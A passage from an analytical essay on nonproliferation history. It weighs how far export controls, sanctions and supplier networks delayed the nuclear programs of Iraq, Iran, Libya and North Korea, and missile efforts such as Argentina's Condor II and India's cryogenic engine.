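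Gaseous diffusion did no better. Iraq approached firms in the United States, West Germany, France and Britain for one essential type of machine, and its engineers failed to copy a British model. In 1987 Iraq's leaders moved most of the team's resources to centrifuges. Laser enrichment research had also produced nothing by then.

### German help with centrifuges

The diffusion team, led by Mahdi Obeidi and now reporting to Hussein Kamel, began working on centrifuges in August 1987. It started with an American design described in open publications and soon ran into trouble. But Kamel also supervised military industry, which gave the team access to the German businessmen who were equipping Iraq's arms and missile factories.

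One of their firms, H+H Metalform, introduced the Iraqis to experts who had worked at MAN, a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. In August 1988 these experts brought secret drawings to Baghdad. Another joined them in 1989, and together they supplied well over a hundred technical reports. Albright calls this help the key to Iraq's steady progress from 1988 to 1990.

Iraqi factories could not make the moving parts precisely enough, so the team ordered components for 50 test machines from European firms, along with machine tools to make more. Tighter export controls kept Iraq from getting the full 50 sets, and German customs officers seized one shipment at Frankfurt airport. A German company had trained about 20 Iraqis in 1989 without knowing why they wanted the training. It canceled a second round of courses in 1990 because the West German government had become suspicious.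 Still, enough parts arrived to keep the research going.

The records also show that the team did not understand why its first centrifuges failed until it imported a German testing machine. The engineers then found the fault and corrected it. Lack of equipment had clearly delayed them, although a more experienced team might have found the fault without the machine.

By August 1990, three years after starting, Iraq had one working centrifuge. That was slower than Kemp's average of 25 months for a basic machine, though the comparison is rough because Iraq spent much of those three years attempting a more advanced design. Iraq's slow progress fits Montgomery's argument that imported designs can be hard to absorb.

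### The crash program of 1990

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United Nations imposed an embargo. Neither of Iraq's main enrichment methods was close to producing material for a bomb. That month the country's leaders ordered their scientists to take highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors and build a weapon within six months.

France and the Soviet Union had supplied this fuel, which contained almost 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before use. Iraq's fastest route to a bomb therefore relied on material that they had sold openly, for peaceful use and under safeguards. If France had insisted on its low-enriched fuel from the beginning, Iraq would have had about a quarter less highly enriched uranium.

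Safeguards could reveal a diversion but not physically prevent it. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990, three months after the secret order to divert it. By January 1991 Iraq was ready to start extracting the uranium, according to the IAEA, but the project overall was several months behind schedule. The Iraq Survey Group names weaknesses in enrichment, uranium recovery and weapon design among the obstacles. The bombing that began in mid-January ended the effort, and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

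### What foreign intelligence missed

Outsiders knew about Iraq's interest in centrifuges before the war, and one of the inspectors' first tasks was to trace that program. According to an early IAEA account, the press had speculated about secret work, but there was no hard information, and national governments held what little else was known.

The electromagnetic program was the inspectors' biggest discovery. It had grown for nine years, partly at Tuwaitha, the research center where the IAEA was already inspecting Iraq's reactors. When the CIA judged in 1983 that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, it overlooked the enrichment program that Iraq had begun the year before. The program stayed hidden partly because the method was obscure and partly because its managers had a policy of doing without foreign help. The centrifuge team, by contrast, bought heavily abroad, and other governments noticed.

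Even there, intelligence agencies missed a great deal. Coalition aircraft bombed most of Iraq's important nuclear sites in 1991, but planners did not know about the centrifuge team's headquarters at Rashdiya or the site at Al Furat where the team planned to build and run its machines. Aircraft damaged a complex at Al Athir, but planners did not know it was meant for developing and assembling nuclear weapons. The plan to divert reactor fuel stayed secret until Kamel defected in 1995.

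The Osirak strike may have made these mistakes more likely. Reiter writes that Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction, and used the loss to suggest that its nuclear ambitions were over. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that an attack can drive a program underground and give the attackers a false sense of security.

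### How far Iraq was from a bomb

Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb range from a few weeks to several years after the bombing began, largely because they concern different routes and different weapons.

| Who made the estimate | Source of material | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's leaders, August 1990 | Reactor fuel | First bomb by about February 1991 | Every step would succeed within six months |
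| IAEA inspectors, according to Albright | Reactor fuel | One device by the middle or end of 1991 | Iraq would solve its remaining technical problems |
| Albright | Electromagnetic plant | Enough material in 1992 at the earliest with low-enriched feed, or mid-1993 without it | The machines would reach their intended output |
| Jafar Dhia Jafar, head of the program, 1990 | Centrifuges | Enough material by 1993 or 1994 | The planned plant of 1,000 machines would open on time |
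| Albright, according to Reiter | Both enrichment methods | Enough material for two bombs by 1995 | The program would continue undisturbed |

The inspectors' estimate, the most relevant to the danger in January 1991, implies that Iraq could have built a single crude device in roughly five to eleven months if the war had not interrupted the work. That device would have been too big for Iraq's existing missiles, and a smaller warhead would have taken much longer. The crude device would also have used up much of Iraq's highly enriched uranium, and Iraq had no working plant to make more.

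The later dates depend on whether Iraq could get its enrichment plants to work. The IAEA thought Iraq was close to producing highly enriched uranium electromagnetically, or at least well advanced. It regarded the low output at Tarmiya as normal for a plant that was just starting up. Albright was less impressed, because the monthly reports from Tarmiya and from the older machines at Tuwaitha showed the same breakdowns again and again. He thought his own earliest dates would probably have slipped by at least another year or two, to between 1993 and 1995.

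The evidence better supports Albright's view, because the machines at Tuwaitha had been enriching uranium since 1988 and still worked poorly in their third year. Some inspectors had at first expected much more of Tarmiya, partly because Jafar led them to believe that Iraq had solved many of its problems.

The centrifuge estimate has a different weakness. Iraq still depended on European parts and machine tools, which the embargo cut off in August 1990. Jafar's date of 1993 or 1994 would therefore have been plausible only if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, or if the embargo had soon ended.

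### The effect of the Osirak strike

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ by a factor of eight. According to Reiter, the CIA put output at about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists at 2, the French at 4 and the Israelis at 8. The Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

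Reiter doubts that Iraq could have evaded them. French technicians had a contractual right to remain at the site until 1989, IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, and France could have cut off the fuel. He concludes that the strike did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the best defender of the opposite view, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to turn to enrichment, which it never mastered. But Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate.

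The secret work at Tuwaitha is a reason to trust inspections less than Reiter does, though Iraq could hide research in another building more easily than it could alter the reactor that inspectors came to see. Reiter also argues that problems with weapon design would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 even if Osirak had survived. This is less convincing, because Iraq began a formal weapons project only in 1987 and 1988, when it expected enriched uranium within a few years. If it had expected plutonium earlier, it might have started on the design earlier too.

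Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the Osirak strike started a secret weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* reports that, by her account, political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best" before the strike. If she is right, the strike made the technical work take longer but may still have brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because Iraq might otherwise not have made a serious attempt.

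Saddam's intentions before 1981 are still disputed. In 1975 he publicly called the French deal the first real step toward an Arab atomic bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who left Iraq, says Saddam directly ordered a weapon in December 1979. But Hussein Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar," and Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, later concluded that Hamza exaggerated.

Jafar told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out its enrichment program without the 1981 attack. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money afterward, and Reiter puts the number of scientists at 400 before the strike and 7,000 later. Most of that growth probably came well after 1981, so the strike seems to have changed Iraq's goals sooner than its spending. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the enrichment office that opened in January 1982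 had at most several hundred staff, and Iraq took serious steps toward a nuclear infrastructure only near the end of its war with Iran, which lasted until 1988.

In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the strike on Osirak had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. If, without the 1991 war and the inspections, Iraq would have had material for its first bomb between 1993 and 1995, a 15-year delay would mean that it would have had the material by 1980 at the latest had there been no strike. Osirak wasn't yet running then. Barak's figure makes sense only if it includes the delay caused by the war and the inspections.

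### Denial and bad management

Bad management was slowing the program before Israel attacked. Saddam had two senior scientists arrested, Hussain al-Shahristani in 1979 for alleged links to a banned party and Jafar in 1980 for complaining about that arrest. He brought Jafar back only in September 1981, three months after the Israeli strike. The Arms Control Association adds that the war with Iran, which began in September 1980, drained money from a program that was already dysfunctional. Suppliers had little to do with these problems.

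The electromagnetic program is the best evidence that Iraq's own weaknesses mattered. Its main equipment was not on the control lists, and its managers say they chose to avoid foreign help, yet it was failing after nine years. Iraq did not have enough trained people to staff two plants at once. According to Hamza, the team produced a tiny amount of highly enriched uranium in 1989 mainly to quiet Jafar's critics. Hamza is a questionable witness, but the production records fit his account, since they list highly enriched uranium in only one short period.

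But Iraq had chosen this method partly to avoid export controls, so some of the time it lost there was an indirect effect of denial. The centrifuge program shows a more direct effect, because it advanced once German experts, drawings and equipment arrived. Access also improved because Obeidi's team was put under Kamel in 1987, after which it could use West German sources that had been closed to it or that nobody had tried.

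As a rough upper estimate, export controls delayed Iraq's centrifuge program by about five and a half years. Iraq set up its enrichment office in January 1982 but did not begin work on centrifuges until August 1987. If controls were the only reason for the wait, and if Iraq could have found the same foreign help in 1982, the program might have started five and a half years earlier, and the opening planned for 1994 would have moved to 1988 or 1989. Both assumptions tend to overstate the effect of the controls, because Iraq's planners also thought centrifuges were too difficult, and an inexperienced team working during the war with Iran might have made little use of the help.

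The low estimate is that denial delayed Iraq by months at most, which would be true if Iraq chose the electromagnetic method only for its simplicity and if the parts that suppliers blocked in 1989 and 1990 did not hold up the research. The evidence does not support a precise figure between the low and high estimates. Braut-Hegghammer finds "gross inefficiencies" in the secret program but still places Iraq on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991, so neither denial nor bad management had stopped the program before the war stopped it.

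## Iran, Libya and North Korea as customers of one supplier network

Iraq's centrifuge team got its foreign help from German engineers and firms, while Iran, Libya and North Korea got theirs from A.Q. Khan, who sold them the centrifuge technology he had brought to Pakistan. No established supplier would sell any of the three an enrichment plant. Because the three countries shared a supplier, the differences between their results must come largely from their own engineers and industry, their leaders' aims, and what other governments did to stop them.

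The comparison is imperfect because Khan sold Iran and Libya an older centrifuge (the P-1) before offering them a better one (the P-2), while North Korea based its program on the P-2. North Korea also seems to have traded missile technology for help from Khan's own laboratory, so it may have received better service than customers who paid money.

### What the network sold

Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). A senior Libyan official thought centrifuges were too demanding for the country's industry, and Libya declined. The network sold drawings and sample parts to Iran in 1987, reached a deal with Libya by 1991, and began supplying Iran again after a new offer in 1993.

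The know-how for Libya's later orders came from one source, but middlemen used companies in thirteen countries to make and ship the equipment. No single government's export controls could have stopped such a network, though intelligence agencies could watch it in many places. Montgomery writes that American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They tracked one load of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and Italy seized the cargo in October 2003. By his account, governments let the network run until it seemed dangerous, so Libya kept receiving equipment for about three more years.

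### Did Khan speed his customers up?

Montgomery cites Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* for the usual view that Khan lowered the barriers to building a bomb and accelerated proliferation. This follows from Kroenig's wider argument that foreign help saves time. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) similarly warned that developing countries trading nuclear and missile technology with one another would get weapons sooner and more cheaply, and that this trade, if unchecked, would eventually make export controls irrelevant.

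In his 2025 essay, Montgomery argues that the network slowed its customers down. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: users gain access to it, put it to work, fit it into their existing systems, and face other governments' efforts to contain it. Khan gave his customers access to a poor design, but not the skills they needed for the later stages. He said that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how."

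Using the same network also made its customers easier to detect. They were all buying parts for the same machines, so a government that could recognize one customer's orders knew what to look for in another's. Montgomery adds that this knowledge helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges, and that early discovery left time for diplomacy while the programs were still small.

Both arguments depend on an assumption about how the customers would have done without Khan. Montgomery has to assume they would have done at least as well, probably by building a simpler centrifuge, while Kroenig has to assume they would have done worse.

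### Iran's twenty years to large-scale enrichment

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran signed nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with organizations in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, but the contracts were never fulfilled. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) gives Iranian officials' account of what followed. In the mid-1980s, Iran tried and failed to get its unfinished power station at Bushehr completed and to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India or the Soviet Union. China supplied technology for uranium conversion, which turns ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use, but Iran could buy nothing else for the fuel cycle. It then decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. Iran had an interest in blaming its secrecy on foreign refusals, but the dates are consistent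 with its account.

The table combines that report with the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Iran searches the technical literature on centrifuges |
| 1987 | The network supplies P-1 drawings and some parts |
| 1994–1996 | The network supplies parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, and drawings of the P-2 |
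| 1999 | Iran first feeds uranium gas into a centrifuge |
| 2001 | Construction begins at Natanz |
| June 2003 | Iran first feeds gas into a centrifuge at the Natanz pilot plant |
| November 2003 | Iran shuts down its first large group of centrifuges under a negotiated suspension |
| January 2006 | Iran resumes enrichment |
| November 2007 | Iran is running 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz |

Iran took twenty years to get from its first purchase to large-scale enrichment. Refusals by suppliers explain little of the delay in the first six years, because the project had a low priority. By Iran's account, only three researchers worked on centrifuges in that period, and they never asked the network for help with their technical problems.

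The delivery dates suggest that a lack of skill slowed Iran over the next few years. By July 1996 Iran had parts for 500 centrifuges, yet it did not run one with uranium until 1999. Some of the parts were so poor that the network handed over the P-2 drawings as compensation. Iran says it left those drawings unused until 2002 because it lacked the ability to make the machine. In 2004 the IAEA was not satisfied with this explanation, because a contractor who said he first saw the drawings in 2002 had modified the design soon afterward. Iran may have been hiding earlier work, or its engineers may have been more capable than it admitted.

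If Iran turned to Khan because other suppliers refused to sell to it, those refusals indirectly caused the years of delay from his bad parts. A legitimate manufacturer would probably have supplied better parts and trained people to use them. Montgomery's evidence that Khan's help was poor is therefore also evidence that refusing legal sales caused delay.

It is harder to say whether Iran would have been faster without Khan. Iran first told inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges from published information and computer models, starting in 1997. The IAEA's experts concluded that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way, and Iran then admitted that it had foreign drawings. Khan clearly gave Iran something it did not have. But the experts were judging the machine Iran had built, so their conclusion does not contradict Kemp's view that Iran could have succeeded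 with a simpler one.

One canceled sale delayed part of Iran's nuclear program without changing the main schedule. In 1993 Iran stopped its own research on important parts of uranium conversion because it expected a foreign supplier to design and build the plant. The contract fell through in 1997, after Iran had lost years of research. Iran kept the drawings, built the plant itself and began testing it in 2004. By November 2007 the plant had produced about 266 tonnes of uranium as gas, but the main enrichment plant at Natanz had used little more than one tonne of the gas. Iran's progress was limited by its centrifuges, so finishing the conversion plant sooner would not have helped.

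Export controls probably mattered more for the P-2. The contractor tried to buy tens of thousands of one component, but the suppliers canceled the orders. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008) judged that Iran would still need key foreign parts to install its next model in large numbers. Montgomery dates the first test of a centrifuge based on a new design to 2009, but Iran told inspectors in November 2007 that it was already testing a new generation of centrifuges without uranium. Either way, Iran took more than a decade to get from the P-2 drawings to a new machine. This fits Kemp's view that controls restrict advanced centrifuges more than basic ones.

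### Sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and air strikes

Most of the outside pressure on Iran came too late to explain those twenty years, and diplomacy accounts for a little over two of them. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a long-term agreement while Iran suspended enrichment, but by August 2005 Iran had resumed uranium conversion, according to the UK government. A 2007 American intelligence estimate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, says Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006 while its weapons work remained halted. American agencies also judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran still had significant technical problems running its centrifuges.

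The UN Security Council (2011) lists six resolutions on Iran passed between 2006 and 2010. The first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and the ban on nuclear sales followed in December 2006. Natanz had nearly 3,000 centrifuges within a year of the ban, before the Stuxnet attack, so the ban can hardly have delayed that step.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to reduce its number of centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions, which slowed its nuclear program. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit. By then, whether Iran decided to build a bomb mattered more than whether it could buy parts.

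In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear program for twelve days. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But early American intelligence assessments put the delay at only a few months, according to McClatchy News.

Outsiders still could not check that estimate in November 2026. Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, which the strikes had not damaged. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and that the bombing began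 before inspectors could make the visit they had planned for the next day. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Iran had also raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent.

The strikes may have delayed Iran's nuclear program by years if Iran lost both its uranium and the means to make new centrifuges. If it kept the uranium and has a working plant, the delay could be much shorter. Export controls matter again because Iran has to replace many machines at once, but the controls' effect is now impossible to separate from that of the bombs.

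### Libya's unused equipment

Libya had been trying to build a centrifuge for years before it bought any from Khan. A foreign expert worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but by Libya's account they never produced a working machine. In 1986 Libya bought a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary, but only partly assembled it and never ran it. Talks about a pilot reprocessing plant got as far as a detailed design, then stopped in the late 1980s before any equipment arrived.

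Libya's first deal with Khan also went badly. The Libyans thought the information was not worth what they had paid. The Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid* reports that the equipment sat in a warehouse in Dubai because of the UN's 1992 embargo on Libya. The IAEA later concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods the network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996. These goods were probably part of the equipment stored in Dubai. If so, the embargo delayed Libya by up to five years but gave Iran parts it might otherwise have waited longer for.

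In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more to Libya, which first tested a single machine successfully in October 2000. Libya then started to connect centrifuges in groups of up to 64, but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. It never put uranium into any of them.

Libya placed a much larger order, eventually for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, without solving these problems. Large quantities of parts arrived from December 2002, but none were rotating parts. The network also supplied documents on weapon design. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, and concluded that the country could not design or make the components.

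Libya is hard for both Kroenig and Montgomery to explain. It received assembled centrifuges and a weapon design, the kind of help that Kroenig expects to save years, and still enriched no uranium. But Montgomery can't easily argue that Khan slowed Libya down, because its earlier attempt had failed without him and its first working centrifuge came from his network. Khan's help seems to have moved Libya forward a little before its shortage of skilled people stopped it again.

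Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. The Bush administration said the seizure of the BBC China's cargo had contributed to the decision. According to the Arms Control Association, the authorities missed another container of P-2 centrifuge parts on the same ship. Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, so the seizure did not start the talks, but it may have sped them up by showing Libya that the program had been discovered.

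Other motives were at least as important. Libya wanted American sanctions lifted, and it opened the talks as the United States was about to invade Iraq. Montgomery suggests that the program may have been partly a bargaining chip from the beginning. Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up little of military value, because the program was still far from a bomb. In this sense the delay helped diplomacy, though Libya's own weakness probably caused more of the delay than suppliers did.

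### North Korea's two routes

North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium and did not need Khan's help. Braun and Chyba write that the country based its reactors on a British design from the 1950s, using published technical literature. North Korea began reprocessing plutonium in 1989. Suppliers had little left to refuse it, although unnamed American officials said that a chemical from a Chinese company later helped North Korea prepare to restart its reprocessing plant.

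Diplomacy interrupted North Korea's plutonium production for longer than any known supplier refusal did. North Korea stopped producing plutonium under an October 1994 agreement with the United States and resumed only after expelling inspectors in December 2002. The CIA thought it had extracted enough for at least two weapons before the freeze. The agreement therefore limited the size of the arsenal for eight years, but may not have delayed the first bomb by that long. After the freeze ended, North Korea said it had reprocessed 8,000 stored fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps six more weapons, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

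The freeze also gave North Korea a reason to find another route to weapons material. According to Braun and Chyba, North Korea sped up its minor research on enrichment after 1994 and turned to Pakistan. Khan's laboratory reportedly began supplying centrifuge drawings and parts in 1998, the year Pakistan tested its version of a North Korean missile. In October 2002 the Bush administration said that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment program, but North Korea denied having one. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* recounts that North Korea openly acknowledged a program in 2009 and showed visiting Americans a newly built plant in November 2010.

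North Korea took about twelve years to get from the first reported help to a centrifuge plant, while Iran took twenty. Montgomery treats North Korea as a partial exception to his argument, and he attributes its faster progress to its choice of the P-2 centrifuge and its quick move to making parts at home. But an early order for aluminum tubes revealed the program, and he thinks other governments could have made better use of that warning.

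The evidence for domestic production of centrifuge parts comes mainly from Joshua Pollack and Scott Kemp, who in 2013 reviewed public sources, including photographs of North Korean factories in state media. Pollack reasoned that North Korea imported many centrifuge parts in the early 2000s, but observers saw few such imports afterward, and it seems to have known how to make the key parts by 2009 at the latest (Star-Advertiser, *U.S. experts*). He told a conference in Seoul that if North Korea no longer imports the goods, "we can't catch them in the act" (Press Herald). He thought domestic production could make export controls, sanctions and interdiction ineffective against the program.

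In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack could not say with confidence that the machines in the photographs were making centrifuge parts, and he wrote that North Korea had "perhaps" mastered production. MIT News likewise said that North Korea "may" have got around the restrictions. A lack of visible imports could also mean that North Korea had become better at hiding them.

### Sanctions and better smuggling

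John Park and Jim Walsh found signs of this in three years of interviews with defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy goods for the regime abroad. They presented the results in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016). They considered only sanctions meant to keep weapons technology and materials out of North Korea, not those meant to punish it or change its policy.

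Sanctions made it riskier for Chinese companies to deal with North Korea, but many kept doing so and asked for higher commissions. These commissions attracted companies that were better at finding and delivering what North Korea wanted. North Korean buyers also moved to China and learned how its market worked. The Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* concludes that the sanctions had not worked and had in some ways improved North Korea's ability to buy.

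It is hard to know how much of the improvement sanctions caused. Trade between China and North Korea rose sharply in the late 2000s, and the two governments made new economic agreements in October 2009. High coal prices gave North Korea more money to spend in China. Its buyers would probably have found better partners even without sanctions. The higher commissions also raised North Korea's costs, and we cannot tell from the interviews how much more it would have bought at ordinary prices. Park and Walsh still favor denial as part of a broader strategy because they expect parts of the nuclear and missile programs to keep needing imports.

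Their findings concern the growth of the arsenal, not the first bomb. The Security Council imposed its first ban on nuclear sales to North Korea only after the 2006 test.

### The three customers compared

The three countries' results track their domestic industry and skill more closely than how severely they were denied supplies. Libya could not use even assembled centrifuges, Iran took more than a decade to make the P-1 centrifuge work, and North Korea probably learned to make the more advanced model at home. Braun and Chyba forecast that such networks would shorten programs. That forecast fits North Korea's enrichment program at best, and Khan's network did not last long enough after 2003 to test the rest of it.

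Iran's enrichment program took eight years longer than North Korea's, but this gap can also be explained without assuming that export controls and supplier restraint hindered Iran more. Iran had only three researchers on the work for about six years and suspended enrichment for another two, which accounts for all eight years. The close match is partly luck, because North Korea started with a better centrifuge and its exact dates are uncertain. The match also doesn't show how long both countries would have taken if they could have bought a plant openly.

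| Program | Time taken | Form of denial | Own industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, enrichment | 20 years, from first purchase (1987) to nearly 3,000 centrifuges (2007) | Refusals by legal suppliers; canceled orders; UN ban from December 2006 | Struggled to make reliable parts until the late 1990s | Large-scale enrichment but no known bomb; strikes destroyed or badly damaged its main plants in 2025 |
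| Libya, enrichment | 12 years, from first deal (1991) to abandonment (2003) | UN embargo from 1992; seizure at sea in 2003 | Very weak; relied on finished parts | No enriched uranium; gave up the program |
| North Korea, plutonium | 17 years, from first reprocessing (1989) to first test (2006), including an eight-year freeze | Few known refusals that mattered | Built its own reactor from published information | Nuclear weapons |
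| North Korea, enrichment | About 12 years, from first reported help (1998) to a plant (2010) | Efforts to track and block imports; UN ban from 2006 | Probably made key parts by 2009 | A second source of material for weapons |

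## Missile programs and the Missile Technology Control Regime

North Korea could trade missile technology to A.Q. Khan's laboratory because it had built a missile industry while the United States and its allies were trying to stop such industries from spreading. Several countries gave up long-range rockets after the MTCR began in 1987, but North Korea, Iran and Pakistan did not. All three now have missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead.

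### Why missiles are harder to withhold

A missile has no single scarce ingredient like fissile material for suppliers to withhold. It combines engines, propellant, guidance and a strong, light structure, and a buyer can look for each in several industries. Chatelus calls missile manufacturing dual-use in three ways, because it shares technology with space rockets, ordinary civilian industry and conventional weapons.

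Space rockets have caused the most disputes. According to Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, the United States needed about 18 months to persuade its six founding partners that they had to control space technology too. France continued to argue that the rules should not block peaceful launchers. A RAND Corporation study commissioned by the Pentagon concluded that no safeguards could prevent a launcher program's technology from being used in missiles. Inspectors can account for the fuel in an exported reactor, but engineers who have learned to build space rockets can use the same skills to build missiles.

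The rules also had a gap from the start, because the Soviet Scud-B's range of 280 kilometers fell just below their 300-kilometer threshold. The founders chose 300 kilometers as roughly the shortest range at which a state in a region like the Middle East might use a nuclear missile. About a dozen countries already had Scuds in 1987, and Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, writes that the negotiators had given up on stopping them and wrote the rules to avoid the issue. Scud technology then became the hardest part of the missile problem, because countries could use it to build larger missiles.

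The two biggest sellers were not members of the regime. The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s, and China's sale to Saudi Arabia of missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometers became public in 1988. Both later promised to follow the regime's guidelines, the Soviet Union in 1990 and China in 1992. China and the United States still disagreed about the M-11, a Chinese missile with a nominal range of 280 kilometers. American officials argued that it would exceed the regime's range threshold with a lighter warhead, and China denied this.

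Members have tightened the system over time. Like nuclear suppliers, they are supposed to notify one another of refusals and not fill orders that another member has refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. But when members compared their national control lists around 1990, they found that the lists did not match. The US Commerce Department could not stop exports of unlisted items on missile grounds, which became embarrassing when some of those exports went to Iraq. In December 1990 the United States adopted a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. The month before, Congress had passed a law requiring sanctions on anyone who took part in trade that the MTCR prohibited, and this law soon affected India.

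### Condor II and Brazil's launcher

Argentina presented its Condor II rocket as a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the real aim was to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. The missiles had a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometers. Many West European firms were supplying the project, some from countries that had joined the MTCR and others from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined.

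The regime's announcement in 1987 had therefore not cut Condor II off from its suppliers. Members made the project a priority at their first policy meeting in September 1988, and the United States pressed Italy and West Germany to enforce their own rules. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure.

Others give the regime much less credit. An analysis published by the Arms Control Association calls its achievements against weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst" and casts doubt on the usual list of successes, including Condor II. Even Karp, who admires the regime, thinks Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others gave up their programs because of a growing norm against missiles, along with the end of the Cold War and the decline of war between states, and not because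 the programs had become technically impossible.

The timing supports Bowen's account, since Condor II relied on European firms and ended about two years after their governments began to act together. But if Karp is right that Argentina could have continued, the embargo worked partly by making the project politically harder to sustain, much as a sanction would. Nobody can give the delay in years, because Argentina never finished the missile. Iraq had another option in modified Soviet Scuds, which it fired at American forces and their allies in 1991.

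Brazil's satellite launcher program, the VLS, lasted longer. Brazil had already used civilian rocket technology in its military missiles and had sold arms to Iran and Iraq, so the United States persuaded France not to sell it rocket engine technology. Bowen reports that by January 1993 the embargo had considerably restricted Brazil's access to what it needed to finish the launcher. But American policy was inconsistent. The Pentagon objected to returning seven rocket casings that Brazil had sent to the United States for heat treatment, but the State Department had them sent back because it did not want to weaken a Brazilian president who favored nonproliferation.

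Brazil joined the regime in 1995, after winning access to American technical help for its launcher. Graham and Mistry (2006), in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, count two Brazilian launch attempts, both failures. Both came in the late 1990s, after the restrictions had eased. The embargo may have set Brazil's engineers back, but the failures suggest that foreign refusals to supply technology were not the launcher's only problem.

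### India's cryogenic engine

The best evidence of delay comes from a rocket engine that India tried to buy from the Soviet Union, because few programs have such a clear forecast of how long they would take with and without foreign help. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, for a rocket that could carry two-tonne communications satellites. According to Frontline, ISRO estimated before it had a seller that developing the engine on its own would take about 15 years and that importing the technology would cut this to six.

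The United States and Japan would not supply India with cryogenic engine technology. France offered its engine for 10 billion rupees, with restrictions on commercial launches, but India's finance ministry rejected the price. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two complete rocket stages and the technology to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees. The engine was about fifty times over the MTCR's limit. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar warned that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure, but nobody listened.

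In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organizations. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract with India, a share of the commercial launch market and about $400 million of work on the International Space Station. The Indian contract was worth less than a third as much as the station work. In July 1993 Russia told India that it would not transfer the technology. Russia agreed to sell ready-made stages instead, and eventually delivered seven.

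In July 1993, ISRO's chairman said that a rocket with an Indian engine would be ready in about four years, while his engineers privately expected to need ten, according to The Hindu. ISRO started its own engine project in April 1994. The engine failed on its first flight in 2010. It first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, as the government told the Parliament of India (2014).

Twenty and a half years passed between Russia's refusal and that flight. ISRO's own forecasts divide them into three parts.

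| Period | Length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 1993 to January 1997 | 3.5 years | Time India would have needed even with Russian help |
| January 1997 to April 2009 | 12.25 years | Extra time for developing the engine alone, starting in April 1994 |
| April 2009 to January 2014 | 4.75 years | Time beyond ISRO's own 15-year forecast |

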